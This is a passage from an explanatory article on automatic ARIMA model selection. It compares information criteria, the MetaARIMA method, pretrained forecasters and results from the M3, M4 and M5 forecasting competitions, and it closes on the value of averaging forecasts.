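| 6 | 210 | 41% | 0.935 | 8.89 | 48 |
| 7 | 330 | 36% | 0.938 | 8.97 | 119 |
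| 8 | 495 | 32% | 0.941 | 9.11 | 255 |

The third column gives the share of series whose chosen orders differ from those in the row above. The interval score is the width of the 95% prediction interval plus a penalty for actual values that fall outside it, scaled in the same way as MASE. Lower scores are better.

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 changed the chosen orders for 47% of the series. The larger set of models includes every model in the smaller one, so the new choices had lower AICc scores. Average MASE still rose slightly, from 0.931 to 0.932. Since lower AICc scores on nearly half the series did not improve the average forecast, the stepwise search's occasional failures to find the lowest AICc probably have little effect on average accuracy.

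The stepwise search's miss in the previous section fits this. The search kept two unnecessary coefficients in a series of about 1,000 values. Estimating a coefficient from n values raises the variance of the one-step forecast errors by a fraction of about 1/n, so the two together raise it by roughly 0.2%.

### Does a larger set of models harm forecasts?

In the M3 competition data, exponential smoothing beat ARIMA on the seasonal series, but ARIMA did better on the yearly ones. According to Hyndman and Khandakar, Hyndman speculated in 2001 that ARIMA did worse on the seasonal series because its family of models is larger, and choosing among more models adds uncertainty.

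A search could plausibly select useless terms by chance. In a long series, adding a useless coefficient lowers AIC about 16% of the time. If a search tried ten useless, unrelated terms, at least one would lower AIC 82% of the time. Real candidate terms are related, so the true probability is lower, but it still grows with the number of candidates.

The table supports the direction of Hyndman's conjecture, but the effect is not large. Accuracy is best at a limit of 4 and 1.1% worse at a limit of 8. Very small sets do more harm, with accuracy 3.3% worse at a limit of 1. The interval score is best at a limit of 2, so the penalty in AICc seems too weak to prevent large models from giving overconfident intervals.

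Petropoulos and colleagues also tested exponential smoothing (ETS) on the same series. Their best set, with eight ETS models, had a MASE of 0.942, about the same as the ARIMA search with 495 combinations of orders. On this much larger collection of series, the number of ARIMA models does not make ARIMA less accurate than ETS.

The kind of model in the set can matter far more than the number of models. With all 19 usable ETS models, the MASE was 1.046. Removing the four whose trends grow by a constant percentage cut the MASE to 0.947 and the interval score from 2,375 to 8.3. A few of those four fit the past data well but produced forecasts that exploded.

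Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test on ARIMA_PLUS, Google's system that removes seasonality before the search. They raised the limit on p + q and measured the geometric mean of MASE across a public collection of forecasting datasets. Accuracy got slightly worse and fitting time rose sharply, so they set the default limit to 2. That leaves six pairs of p and q, compared with 21 at a limit of 5.

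They give two reasons for the result. The search optimizes only the trend component, and it uses AIC, which is not the measure used to score the forecasts. The test does not cover P and Q, because the system searches only for p and q. Using the last 2,048 values for the trend model instead of the last 128 improved MASE by only 1.86% and increased training time by about 58%.

### AICc, BIC or held-out data?

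The argument for AICc is that it, like AIC, is asymptotically optimal for the squared error of one-step forecasts, so in long series it selects models that do about as well as the best candidate. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that BIC has no such link to forecasting.

BIC's advantage is that it is consistent, meaning that if the true model is among the candidates, the probability of selecting it approaches 1 as the series grows. With AIC, the chance of adding useless terms stays constant. *A first econometric analysis of the CRIX family* (2020), a study of a cryptocurrency index, makes this case for BIC and warns that AIC tends to choose too many parameters.

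Fitting the true orders does not always give the best forecasts. *SALSA* (2024), which presents a fast method for fitting autoregressions to very long series, uses moving-average models as an example. An invertible moving-average model is equivalent to an autoregression with infinitely many terms, but the best number of terms to estimate is finite and depends on the number of observations.

Suppose a series of 100 values has one strong autoregressive term, and a forecaster is deciding whether to add a second with true coefficient φ₂. Leaving it out raises the one-step error variance by about φ₂², while estimating it raises the variance by about 1/100. The term is therefore worth including only if φ₂ is larger than about 0.1 in absolute value.

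AIC includes the term if its estimated coefficient exceeds about 0.14 in absolute value, and BIC includes it if the coefficient exceeds about 0.21. The table gives the average increase in error variance under each rule, assuming the estimate is normally distributed around φ₂ with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| True φ₂ | Always leave out | Always include | Choose by AIC | Choose by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
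| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

BIC is better when the extra term is useless and AIC when it is moderately strong, but neither advantage is much more than 1% of the error variance. This agrees with the real-data results of Petropoulos and colleagues, whose conclusions changed little when they replaced AICc with AIC or BIC.

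The row for 0.1 also shows that the automatic search in the section on autocorrelation plots made a less serious mistake than it seemed. The search usually got the orders wrong by dropping a true second coefficient of 0.1, but at n = 100, including a term of that size reduces forecast error by almost exactly as much as estimating it adds.

A forecaster can choose among candidates more directly by keeping the one that best forecasts held-out data. This works for any error measure and any horizon, whereas AICc is based on one-step errors.

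Hyndman and Khandakar argue that a single series usually gives too few held-out errors to choose a model reliably, so they prefer a penalized measure of in-sample fit. Suppose the second autoregressive coefficient, φ₂, is 0.2, and leaving that term out raises the error variance by 4%. Even if both models' coefficients were known exactly, the worse model would have the smaller squared error on about 37% of hold-outs with 12 one-step errors. It would take about 400 held-out errors to separate the two models by two standard errors. AIC, calculated on 100 values, chooses the wrong model about 28% of the time.

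Held-out selection also takes more computing time, because the software must fit each model at least twice, and more times with a rolling origin. It is most useful for a few large decisions, such as choosing between d = 0 and d = 1 or between logarithms and raw data, where the candidates can differ by much more than 4%.

### What knowing the true orders is worth

On simulated data, a researcher can measure the loss from order selection directly by giving a second model the true orders. Ebrahim and colleagues did this with what they call an Oracle ARIMA, which estimates only the coefficients. They used 200 series from each of three non-seasonal processes, with 24 observations per series and a 12-step horizon:

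- an autoregression with φ = 0.7
- a mixed model with φ = 0.6 and θ = 0.4
- an ARIMA(1,1,1) model with φ = 0.5, θ = 0.3 and a drift of 0.3 per period

AutoARIMA's error was 9.9% to 13.9% higher than the oracle's. This gap is much larger than the differences between criteria above, partly because the series are short. In a series of 24 values, each unnecessary coefficient adds about 4% to the one-step error variance, or 2% to the typical size of an error.

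Extra coefficients alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The oracle also knows d, and a wrong d adds more forecast error than extra coefficients do. For the first process, a random-walk forecast has about 60% more error variance at step 12 than the correct model with an estimated mean. If the KPSS test led to unnecessary differencing on even a minority of the series, that could account for much of the gap.

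The researchers added this check after seeing their main results, and it covers only non-seasonal orders. They also tried it on a seasonal process with 24 observations, but did not interpret the result because 156 of the 200 oracle fits failed to converge. The accuracy lost by choosing P, D and Q on short series is therefore unmeasured. This loss should shrink as series get longer, because the forecast error added by an unnecessary coefficient falls in proportion to 1/n and the tests for d become more reliable.

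### Learning good orders from other series

A single series has too few held-out errors to choose between orders, but a large collection of series has millions. *MetaARIMA* (Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares, 2026) uses such a collection to learn which orders tend to forecast well for which kinds of series.

They allow p and q from 0 to 4, and d, P, D and Q from 0 to 1, which gives 400 configurations for seasonal data. For yearly data there are 50. The training stage uses the M4 competition's monthly, quarterly and yearly series, with a separate system for each frequency:

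1. Fit every configuration to every series and measure its MASE on a held-out stretch. This takes about 30 million fits.
2. For each series, mark the best quarter of the configurations as good. Many configurations forecast almost equally well, so the identity of the single best one is largely luck.
3. Describe each series by 42 features, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality.
4. Train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the good configurations from the features. To simplify the task, the system first compresses the 400 yes-or-no marks into 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and it expands the predictions back afterwards.

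For a new series, the trained system gives each configuration a score and draws up a shortlist of 25. The highest score goes in first. After that, each choice balances the score against similarity to the configurations already on the list:

$$0.75\times\text{predicted score}-0.25\times\text{highest correlation with a chosen configuration}.$$

The correlation measures whether two configurations had large errors on the same M4 series. A candidate with a score of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.95 gets 0.36. One with a score of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.40 gets 0.43, so it goes on the list first.

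The last stage, successive halving, uses only the new series. For monthly data, the software fits all 25 candidates to the latest 48 months, keeps the 12 with the lowest AICc, and doubles the window. It continues, cutting the candidates to 6, then 3, then 1, and fits the last one to the whole history.

The shortlist can contain models with different d and D, whose AICc scores are not comparable, so ranking by AICc may favor one level of differencing for reasons unrelated to forecasting. The damage is probably limited, because the models were shortlisted by their held-out errors.

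### How MetaARIMA compares with AutoARIMA

Cerqueira and colleagues tested the system, without retraining, on series from the first M competition (M1), M3 and a tourism forecasting competition. The table gives average MASE.

| Dataset | Series | MetaARIMA | AutoARIMA | AutoETS | AutoTheta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 617 | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.923 |
| M1 quarterly | 203 | 1.703 | 1.688 | 1.661 | 1.667 |
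| M1 yearly | 181 | 3.820 | 3.791 | 3.957 | 3.659 |
| M3 monthly | 1,428 | 0.714 | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.724 |
| M3 quarterly | 756 | 1.140 | 1.233 | 1.144 | 1.119 |
| M3 yearly | 645 | 3.090 | 3.131 | 2.695 | 2.610 |
| Tourism monthly | 366 | 1.166 | 1.217 | 1.257 | 1.435 |
| Tourism quarterly | 427 | 1.495 | 1.618 | 1.599 | 1.648 |
| Tourism yearly | 518 | 3.477 | 3.635 | 3.630 | 3.448 |

MetaARIMA beat AutoARIMA on seven of the nine datasets, by 1% to 8%, and lost by less than 1% on the other two. It had the lowest error of the four methods on all the monthly datasets, but AutoTheta beat it on every yearly dataset. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that short yearly series contain too little data for informative features, and that 50 configurations leave little room for improvement.

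The gain over AutoARIMA can't all come from the learned shortlist, because the two methods search different sets of models. AutoARIMA allows up to two seasonal autoregressive and two seasonal moving-average terms, and chooses d and D by its usual tests. MetaARIMA allows at most one of each seasonal term and treats d and D as part of the configuration.

A fixed choice of configuration doesn't work because even the best ones ranked among the worst on some series. Across the monthly datasets, ARIMA(1,1,1)(1,0,0) had the best average rank, followed by ARIMA(0,1,2)(1,0,0). Both take an ordinary difference but no seasonal one. That may be a safe default, because a seasonal autoregressive coefficient can shrink towards zero when a series has little seasonality, while a seasonal difference can't be partly applied. Larger models did slightly better on average, but the largest were not the best.

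Accuracy also depended on the length of the shortlist, improving as it grew from 5 to about 20 candidates, peaking at 30 and then getting steadily worse. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting a validation set, but the final stage selects by AICc on the training data, without a validation set. A more likely explanation is that each additional candidate has a lower predicted score, so a longer list includes more poor forecasters that AICc could select.

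In their tests of the final stage, successive halving on recent data had the best average rank, followed by scoring the candidates on random blocks that each held 40% of the training data. Scoring them on the whole training set came last, which is also evidence against using AICc on the full history. Recent data may be a better guide when a series changes over time.

The settings may make MetaARIMA look slightly better than it is. Cerqueira and colleagues varied them on the same test datasets, and their defaults of 25 candidates and a weight of 0.75 on the predicted score were close to the best values. But marking half the configurations as good would have worked better than the default of a quarter.

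### Does MetaARIMA process less data?

Cerqueira and colleagues also report that MetaARIMA processes 65.7% fewer observations than AutoARIMA when choosing models for the M3 monthly series (4,847,310 against 14,140,044). AutoARIMA's total is exactly 94 times the 150,426 observations in the training parts of these series, so the comparison assumes that AutoARIMA fits 94 models to every series.

The R function's stepwise search fits at most 94 models, and it fitted 14 on the logged airline series. StatsForecast, the Nixtla library that Cerqueira and colleagues used, has the same setting for its stepwise search.

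MetaARIMA's total is easy to reproduce. An average M3 monthly series has 105 training months, so successive halving reads

$$25\times48+12\times96+6\times105+3\times105 = 3{,}297$$

observations, or about 31 full passes through the series. Calculating the features takes one more pass.

MetaARIMA therefore saves data only if AutoARIMA fits more than about 32 models per series. At 14 fits per series, AutoARIMA would process 2.1 million observations, less than half of MetaARIMA's total. That total also excludes the 30 million training fits, but users don't have to repeat them because Cerqueira and colleagues have published a trained version. The main reason to use MetaARIMA is its accuracy, because AutoARIMA may rarely fit enough models for MetaARIMA to save data.

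### MetaARIMA against three pretrained forecasters

On the monthly datasets, Cerqueira and colleagues also ran three pretrained forecasters without any further training: Amazon's Chronos-2, Salesforce's Moirai 2 and Google's TimesFM.

| Dataset | MetaARIMA | AutoARIMA | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| M3 monthly | 0.714 | 0.737 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.723 |
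| Tourism monthly | 1.166 | 1.217 | 1.166 | 1.250 | 1.359 |

Chronos-2 was the most accurate on M1 and M3 and tied with MetaARIMA on the tourism data. MetaARIMA outperformed TimesFM on all three datasets, but Moirai 2 was clearly better than MetaARIMA on M3, which has the most series. The results therefore only partly support Cerqueira and colleagues' conclusion that MetaARIMA outperforms both TimesFM and Moirai 2.

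The pretrained models' advantage depends heavily on the dataset. Chronos-2 beat AutoARIMA by about 6% on M3 and 4% on the tourism series, where AutoARIMA beat Moirai 2 and TimesFM. Better order selection closed most of the gap to Chronos-2 on M1, all of it on the tourism series and about half on M3.

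## What did competitions find when ARIMA met machine learning?

Better order selection changes ARIMA's average error by a few percent. Forecasting competitions show how that compares with switching to another method. Entrants have every reason to run their methods well, and they can't tune them to the held-out values. Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher at the University of Nicosia, has organised the best-known contests, the M competitions, since 1982.

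ARIMA had a poor record even before machine learning arrived. According to Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), simple methods beat it in a 1979 study by Makridakis and Hibon and again in the first two M competitions.

### M3: ARIMA and a neural network finish level

The third competition, which Makridakis and Hibon describe in *The M3-competition* (2000), had 3,003 series: 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 of other kinds. One entrant was an automated neural network. The ARIMA forecasts came from Forecast Pro, whose ARIMA-only set is listed in the results as "Box-Jenkins", and from Autobox, which entered three versions.

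*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reprints many of the published scores. Hyndman later rescored some of the original forecasts and added R's automatic functions to the comparison. Most of his sMAPE values are slightly lower than the published ones, and he could not identify why.

| Method | Published sMAPE | Rescored sMAPE | Rescored MASE |
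|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.0 | 12.8 | 1.39 |
| Forecast Pro, all models | 13.2 | 13.1 | 1.47 |
| Exponential smoothing, damped trend | 13.6 | – | – |
| Forecast Pro, ARIMA only | 14.0 | 13.7 | 1.54 |
| Automated neural network | 14.1 | – | – |
| Autobox, best of three | 14.4 | 13.8 | 1.51 |
| Naive 2 | 15.5 | – | – |
| ETS in R | – | 13.1 | 1.43 |
| auto.arima in R | – | 13.6 | 1.45 |

ARIMA and the neural network were almost equally accurate. The network's error was slightly lower one step ahead (9.0 against 9.2) and slightly higher 18 steps ahead (19.6 against 19.3). Both had about 10% less error than Naive 2 and about 7% more than Theta.

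The auto.arima function did a little better than the ARIMA programs from 2000, but this is not a competition result, because Hyndman ran it years after the held-out values became public. The function's rule for seasonal differencing also comes partly from M3 data. Hyndman and Khandakar mention that an automatic search over a restricted set of exponential smoothing (ETS) models beat every M3 entry on short-term forecasts of seasonal series, but that test also came after the competition.

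An ARIMA program run without supervision can also fail to fit a model. In freerangestats.info's *X13-SEATS-ARIMA as an automated forecasting tool* (2015), the US Census Bureau's program could not fit a model to 412 of the 3,003 series without manual help, and its forecasts for the rest were on average slightly worse than auto.arima's.

In 2011, eleven years after the M3 results, Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos published a competition that compared 22 neural networks and related methods with 11 statistical methods on part of the monthly M3 data. Theta had an sMAPE of 14.9, ahead of the best network at 15.2. Autobox, an automatic ARIMA program, had an sMAPE of 16.0 and was less accurate than the best network but more accurate than all the others.

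### The 2018 study: ten learners on 1,045 short series

Makridakis and colleagues ran a larger test after failing to get the details behind a published stock-market forecast that looked too good. They took 1,045 monthly M3 series of 81 to 126 months, held out the last 18 months of each, and fitted every method to each series separately. Eight methods were statistical, including auto.arima. The ten machine-learning methods included two ordinary neural networks, two recurrent ones (which carry information from one time step to the next), regression trees, nearest neighbours and support vector regression.

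Most of the machine-learning models predicted each month from at most the previous five, so their inputs did not include the same month a year earlier. This made preprocessing important. For a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, removing the seasonal pattern first cut the one-step MASE from 0.67 to 0.57. Taking first differences instead raised it to 0.86.

The study chose the preprocessing that gave the perceptron its lowest MASE on the held-out months, then used it for all the learners. This gave the perceptron a small unfair advantage, because a forecaster doesn't know the future values when choosing how to prepare the data. ARIMA was still more accurate than every learner one step ahead, with an sMAPE of 7.2% against 8.2% for the best of them. Naive 2, at 8.6%, beat eight of the ten learners.

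Only the two best learners went on to the 18-month test:

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Computing time (naive forecast = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 10.89 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Average of three exponential smoothing methods | 10.97 | 0.91 | 2.7 |
| ETS | 11.26 | 0.92 | 57 |
| ARIMA | 11.28 | 0.89 | 74 |
| Bayesian neural network | 12.09 | 0.93 | 142 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 12.29 | 0.96 | 246 |
| Naive 2 | 12.77 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

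ARIMA ranked first of all the methods on MASE and sixth on sMAPE. Its lead on MASE came from the first six months, when it scored 0.61 and its closest rivals scored 0.64.

The two networks in the table forecast one month ahead and then fed each forecast back in as an input for the next. Training a separate network for each of the 18 horizons instead raised the perceptron's MASE from 0.96 to 1.01 and took about 4,000 times as long as the naive forecast.

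The abstract overstates the result when it describes the learners as "dominated" on both measures and at all horizons. On MASE, the Bayesian network was only 4% behind ARIMA and slightly ahead of two of the exponential smoothing methods. The sMAPE results are much clearer, because every statistical method except Naive 2 beat both networks.

Overfitting probably explains the poor results. With five inputs, the perceptron had 11 hidden units and therefore 78 weights to estimate from at most about 100 rows, whereas the airline model has two coefficients. The learners that fitted the history most closely were among the worst forecasters. A radial basis function network, for example, had an in-sample squared error about a third lower than ARIMA's but a one-step sMAPE of 9.6%.

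### Were the series too short?

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, replied that the 2018 result holds only for very short series. They collected 90 series from several fields and cut each to 1,000 observations. They trained ten methods on the first 18 values, forecast the next value, added that value to the training data and repeated until the series ended. The resulting learning curve shows how accuracy changes as the training set grows.

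The five statistical methods were auto.arima, ETS, Theta, seasonal naive and TBATS, a form of exponential smoothing for complex seasonal patterns. The machine-learning methods, none of them neural networks, were a random forest, a Gaussian process, two kinds of piecewise regression and a penalized linear regression. They used the last ten values as input.

For one-step forecasts, the statistical methods were more accurate when the training set was no longer than the series in the 2018 study, which had at most 144 values according to the reply. With longer training sets, the machine-learning methods overtook them. For forecasts up to 18 steps ahead, the machine-learning methods caught up but did not pull ahead.

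Machine learning does less well when methods are scored individually. The table shows each method's average rank among the ten, across all series and training lengths. An average method would score 5.5.

| Method | One step ahead | 18 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based regression | 5.11 | 4.95 |
| ARIMA | 5.26 | 4.77 |
| ETS | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| Random forest | 5.39 | 5.74 |
| Penalized linear regression | 5.54 | 4.97 |
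| Theta | 5.73 | 6.12 |
| Seasonal naive | 6.28 | 6.98 |

ARIMA ranked second one step ahead and first at 18 steps. The two methods closest to it in accuracy at 18 steps are also similar models. Penalized linear regression on past values is an autoregression with shrunken coefficients, and the rule-based method fits different linear equations to different ranges of the inputs. The more flexible random forest did worse. The experiment supports the claim that series length matters, but gives little reason to replace ARIMA on a single series of up to 1,000 values.

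Cerqueira and colleagues advise practitioners to collect as much data as possible. That works for hourly or daily data, but a monthly series takes 83 years to reach 1,000 values. Businesses with short series usually have many of them, though, and one model can learn from all of them at once.

### M4: the combinations win and the pure learners fail

The fourth competition ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018, according to University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*, and used 100,000 series, more than thirty times as many as M3. The organisers' main benchmark, Comb, was the plain average of three exponential smoothing methods: one with no trend, one with a linear trend and one with a trend that levels off. They also ran automatic ARIMA and ETS for comparison.

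In M4, ARIMA again finished in the middle. Its OWA was 0.903, about 10% better than Naive 2, much as in M3. Comb (0.898) and ETS (0.908) scored almost the same as ARIMA, while the winner scored 0.821.

The entries that used machine learning alone did badly. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reported that none of the six beat Comb and only one beat Naive 2. But the top two entries both used machine learning in part.

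Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network. The method used smoothing coefficients and seasonal factors specific to each series to divide out its level and seasonal pattern. A network with weights shared across many series then forecast what was left, and the method multiplied the level and seasonal pattern back in. The exponential smoothing did the job of the preprocessing in the 2018 study, but training adjusted its coefficients together with the network weights, based on the network's forecast errors.

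The runner-up, from Montero-Manso and colleagues, used machine learning only to weight an average of forecasts from standard methods, including auto.arima. Boosted decision trees set the weights for each series based on its features. They were trained on how well the methods had forecast held-out parts of other series.

The top two entries also produced 95% prediction intervals that contained about 95% of the actual values, which the organisers had not seen any method do before.

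The winning margin was modest. Smyl's sMAPE was 9.4% lower than Comb's, and the median of four automatic statistical forecasts, including ARIMA, had an OWA of 0.848, only 3% worse than Smyl's. More recently, Ebrahim and colleagues compared Google's pretrained TimesFM-3 with M4 entries on 1,000 of the monthly series and found it level with those that had ranked fifth to seventh in the competition.

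### Why one model can match thousands

Smyl's network and the runner-up's weights were both trained globally. This was surprising because global training was usually justified by similarity among the series. M4's series came from unrelated fields and did not cover the same dates.

*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) shows that series don't need to resemble one another for a global method to match local ones. A local method such as auto.arima always returns the same forecast for the same series, so its forecasts for a thousand products amount to a single function from histories to forecasts, which a global method could in principle learn. Ordinary regression has no such guarantee, because two cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes.

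This proves only that a suitable global model exists, and it assumes that the model uses the whole history of each series. Suppose two products are both 10 units above their mean this month. The first follows an autoregression with φ = 0.6, so its forecast is 6 units above the mean, and the second has φ = −0.5, so its forecast is 5 units below. A global model that uses only the latest month has to give both the same forecast. With the last two years as input, it has enough information to distinguish them, because the second series keeps jumping from one side of its mean to the other. A global model therefore needs more of each series' history than the local models it replaces.

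It can afford one, because its coefficients are estimated from all the data. Montero-Manso and Hyndman make this precise with a standard bound from learning theory. Scale the errors to lie between 0 and 1, and let there be K independent series with N effective observations each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on new data is less than the average error on the training data plus

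$$\sqrt{\frac{C+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}},$$

where C is the logarithm of the number of different fits the method can choose from. Suppose a local method picks one of 10 models for each of 1,000 series. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to do that, and the number grows with every series added. A global method could choose among 10¹⁰⁰⁰ functions before its bound became as loose. The bound describes the worst case, so a better bound doesn't guarantee better forecasts, but it explains why a complicated global model may overfit less than thousands of simple local ones.

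Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested deliberately crude global models that had no information about seasonality. On the 617 monthly series of the first M competition, auto.arima needs about 1,600 coefficients in total, but a single autoregression with 25 lags, fitted to all the series by least squares, forecast more accurately. The error fell by almost 30% when the model went from 12 lags to 13, because it could then use the change that occurred in the same month a year earlier.

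They also split the monthly M4 series into ten groups at random and fitted one linear model to each. These ten models beat both the single linear model and the local methods. The improvement comes from the extra coefficients, which the large collection had enough data to estimate. It can't come from grouping similar series, because the series in a random group are no more alike than those in the whole collection.

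Local methods sometimes beat global models. On the monthly M3 series, the global linear model was much less accurate than auto.arima, ETS and Theta, and a global neural network came close to them but did not beat them. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman pooled all 100,000 M4 series and gave the global models only the last 12 values, the local methods were more accurate. A network that also received the frequency and other features of each series beat the local methods.

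Two choices in the study favor the global models a little. The claim that 25 lags beat auto.arima comes from a plot of test error against the number of lags, which a forecaster would not have when choosing that number. This probably matters little, because the error fell fairly steadily as the number of lags grew. The more serious limitation is that the study compared the global models only with single local methods. Montero-Manso and Hyndman left out averages of several methods because global models can be averaged too, but the best statistical entries in M4 were averages.

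### M5: boosted trees on Walmart's sales

Some practitioners found M4 unlike their own work. *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (Brundage, 2019) praised the competition but noted such differences. M5, which ran from March to June 2020 on the data-science site Kaggle, was much closer to a real forecasting job. Its data were daily unit sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin over about five and a half years (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Entrants had to forecast the next 28 days for all 30,490 combinations of product and store. They also received prices, a calendar of holidays and events, and the days on which stores accepted food-assistance benefits.

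Many products sell nothing on most days, and this affects how to score the forecasts. Suppose an item sells one unit on three days out of ten and none on the others. A forecast of zero every day has a mean absolute error of 0.30, and a forecast of the true average, 0.3, has an error of 0.42. Absolute errors would therefore reward a forecast that leaves the shelf empty. With squared errors, the true average scores 0.21 and zero scores 0.30. The organisers therefore used RMSSE, the squared-error version of MASE, which is the square root of

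$$\frac{\text{mean squared forecast error over the 28 days}}{\text{mean squared change from one day to the next in the training data}}.$$

They also added the forecasts up to eleven higher levels, such as departments, stores and states, for a total of 42,840 series. Within each level, series with higher dollar sales counted for more, and the twelve levels counted equally.

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won with LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees. It builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the ones before it. Im trained separate models for each store, for each product category in a store and for each department in a store. Each kind came in two versions, only one of which used its own earlier forecasts as inputs. The forecast for each product was the simple average of the six models that applied to it, out of 220 in total.

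Most of the other top entries with available descriptions also used LightGBM. The third-placed team averaged 43 recurrent neural networks. All of the top 50 entries learned from many series at once.

The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks fitted an automatic exponential smoothing model to each product in each store and added up the forecasts for the higher levels. Its overall score was 0.67, and Im's was 0.52, or 22.4% lower. The table compares the two at several levels. The exponential smoothing scores are calculated from the percentages by which that model beat another benchmark.

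| Level | Series | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 53% |
| Store | 10 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Department in a store | 70 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 21% |
| Product | 3,049 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 5% |
| Product in a store | 30,490 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 3% |
| All twelve levels | 42,840 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 22% |

Machine learning improved accuracy by only 3% for a single product in a single store. The large gains were at the top nine levels of aggregation, which contain just 154 series but make up three quarters of the score.

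Small improvements in each product's forecast can greatly improve the forecast of total sales, because errors shared across products add up while random errors mostly cancel. If 30,490 forecasts each miss by about one unit at random, their sum misses by about 175 units. If the method also underestimates a holiday by 0.02 units per product, that alone makes the sum 610 units too low. A method that gets weekends, holidays and promotions right across all products therefore improves the forecast of the total far more than the forecast of any one product.

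No ARIMA benchmark beat exponential smoothing, so Im's error was at least 22% lower than that of any ARIMA benchmark. One ARIMA benchmark forecast total sales and divided the forecast among the products. Adding promotions and events as regressors made it 13% more accurate. The improved version's error was at least 0.67, so the plain version's was at least 0.77, and Im's error was about a third lower than the plain version's.

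These ARIMA scores are weak evidence of how accurately ARIMA would forecast each product, and most of the product series have too many zeros for it. The benchmarks show more clearly how much the extra information helped. Exponential smoothing also improved by 6% overall and by 25% for total sales when it was given data on promotions and events.

### Why M5 suited global training

The M5 series all covered the same dates, unlike those in M4, and a model could use what happened to one product to forecast another. A product that first went on sale in the spring has no Christmas in its history, so a local model can't learn how Christmas affects its sales, but a global model can learn this from other products in the department. The same is true of a price cut on a product that has never been discounted.

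There was also far more data. With 30,490 series and 1,913 training days, a single table could hold up to 58 million rows, while each learner in the 2018 study had about a hundred. Montero-Manso and Hyndman had similarly found that global models with very short memories beat the local methods by a wide margin on two other collections with many zeros, one of retail products and one of car parts.

M5 differed from M4 in several ways at once. Its series were related, its data included prices and events, and almost all the strong entrants used global models, so the results can't separate the contributions of shared training, extra information and non-linear trees. Makridakis and colleagues credit all three, along with better handling of seasonality. The benchmark results suggest that prices and promotions account for part of the gain, and that comparisons that withhold them from ARIMA overstate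 the advantage of trees.

Using machine learning did not guarantee success. Of the 5,507 teams, 415 (7.5%) beat the exponential smoothing benchmark, and fewer than half beat a forecast that repeated the last day's sales. Another 257 teams had submitted forecasts that would have beaten exponential smoothing but chose others as their final entry, probably because those had better validation scores.

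The ranking also depended on the scoring rule. Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 entries and the exponential smoothing benchmark by average rank over all 42,840 series, without weighting by dollar sales. The benchmark finished ahead of nine of the 50, including the competition's runner-up, and Im placed 13th among the 50. The best entries had focused on expensive products with high sales because those counted most toward the competition score.

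M5 covers one retailer, and a company with forty monthly series and no price data is in a position more like M3 or M4. The organisers restrict their conclusion to retail sales, where it is well supported, since LightGBM had also won two earlier Kaggle competitions, on grocery sales and restaurant visitors.

### What a combination adds

In all these competitions, averages of several forecasts did well, and ARIMA was often more useful in an average than on its own. When Hyndman rescored M3, the plain average of the ETS and auto.arima forecasts had an sMAPE of 12.77, compared with 13.07 for ETS alone and 13.57 for auto.arima alone. The average matched Theta, the best method in the original competition, and beat every commercial program he rescored. According to freerangestats.info, the Census Bureau's ARIMA program also worked well in an average, despite its mediocre results alone.

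It may seem odd that averaging a good forecast with a worse one improves it. Let the errors of two unbiased forecasts have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. The error variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}.$$

Suppose the forecast errors have a standard deviation of σ₁ = 1 for ETS and σ₂ = 1.04 for ARIMA, with a correlation of 0.85. The average of the two forecasts then has an error variance of 0.962 and a standard deviation of 0.981, about 2% below that of ETS alone. The gain in M3 was also about 2%. With a correlation of 0.98, the average would be slightly worse than ETS, so averaging helps only if the two methods' errors differ enough. The errors of ARIMA and ETS do, because the two methods choose their trends and seasonal patterns in different ways.

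Averaging also reduces the damage from a bad choice of orders. An unnecessary difference may ruin an ARIMA forecast for one series, but averaging that forecast equally with one from ETS halves the harm.

In M4, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. In M5, the average of the exponential smoothing and ARIMA benchmarks was more accurate than either one alone, and the top three teams all averaged several machine-learning models. Beating auto.arima is therefore a fairly weak test of a machine-learning method. A harder test is beating the average of ARIMA, ETS and Theta, which takes only a few lines of code to compute.

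Averaging also improves neural network forecasts. Makridakis and co-authors later tested deep-learning models on the M3 series. Averages of many networks beat most of the individual statistical methods, especially on monthly series and at long horizons, but they took far more computing time.

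## Do pretrained forecasters now beat an automatically chosen ARIMA?

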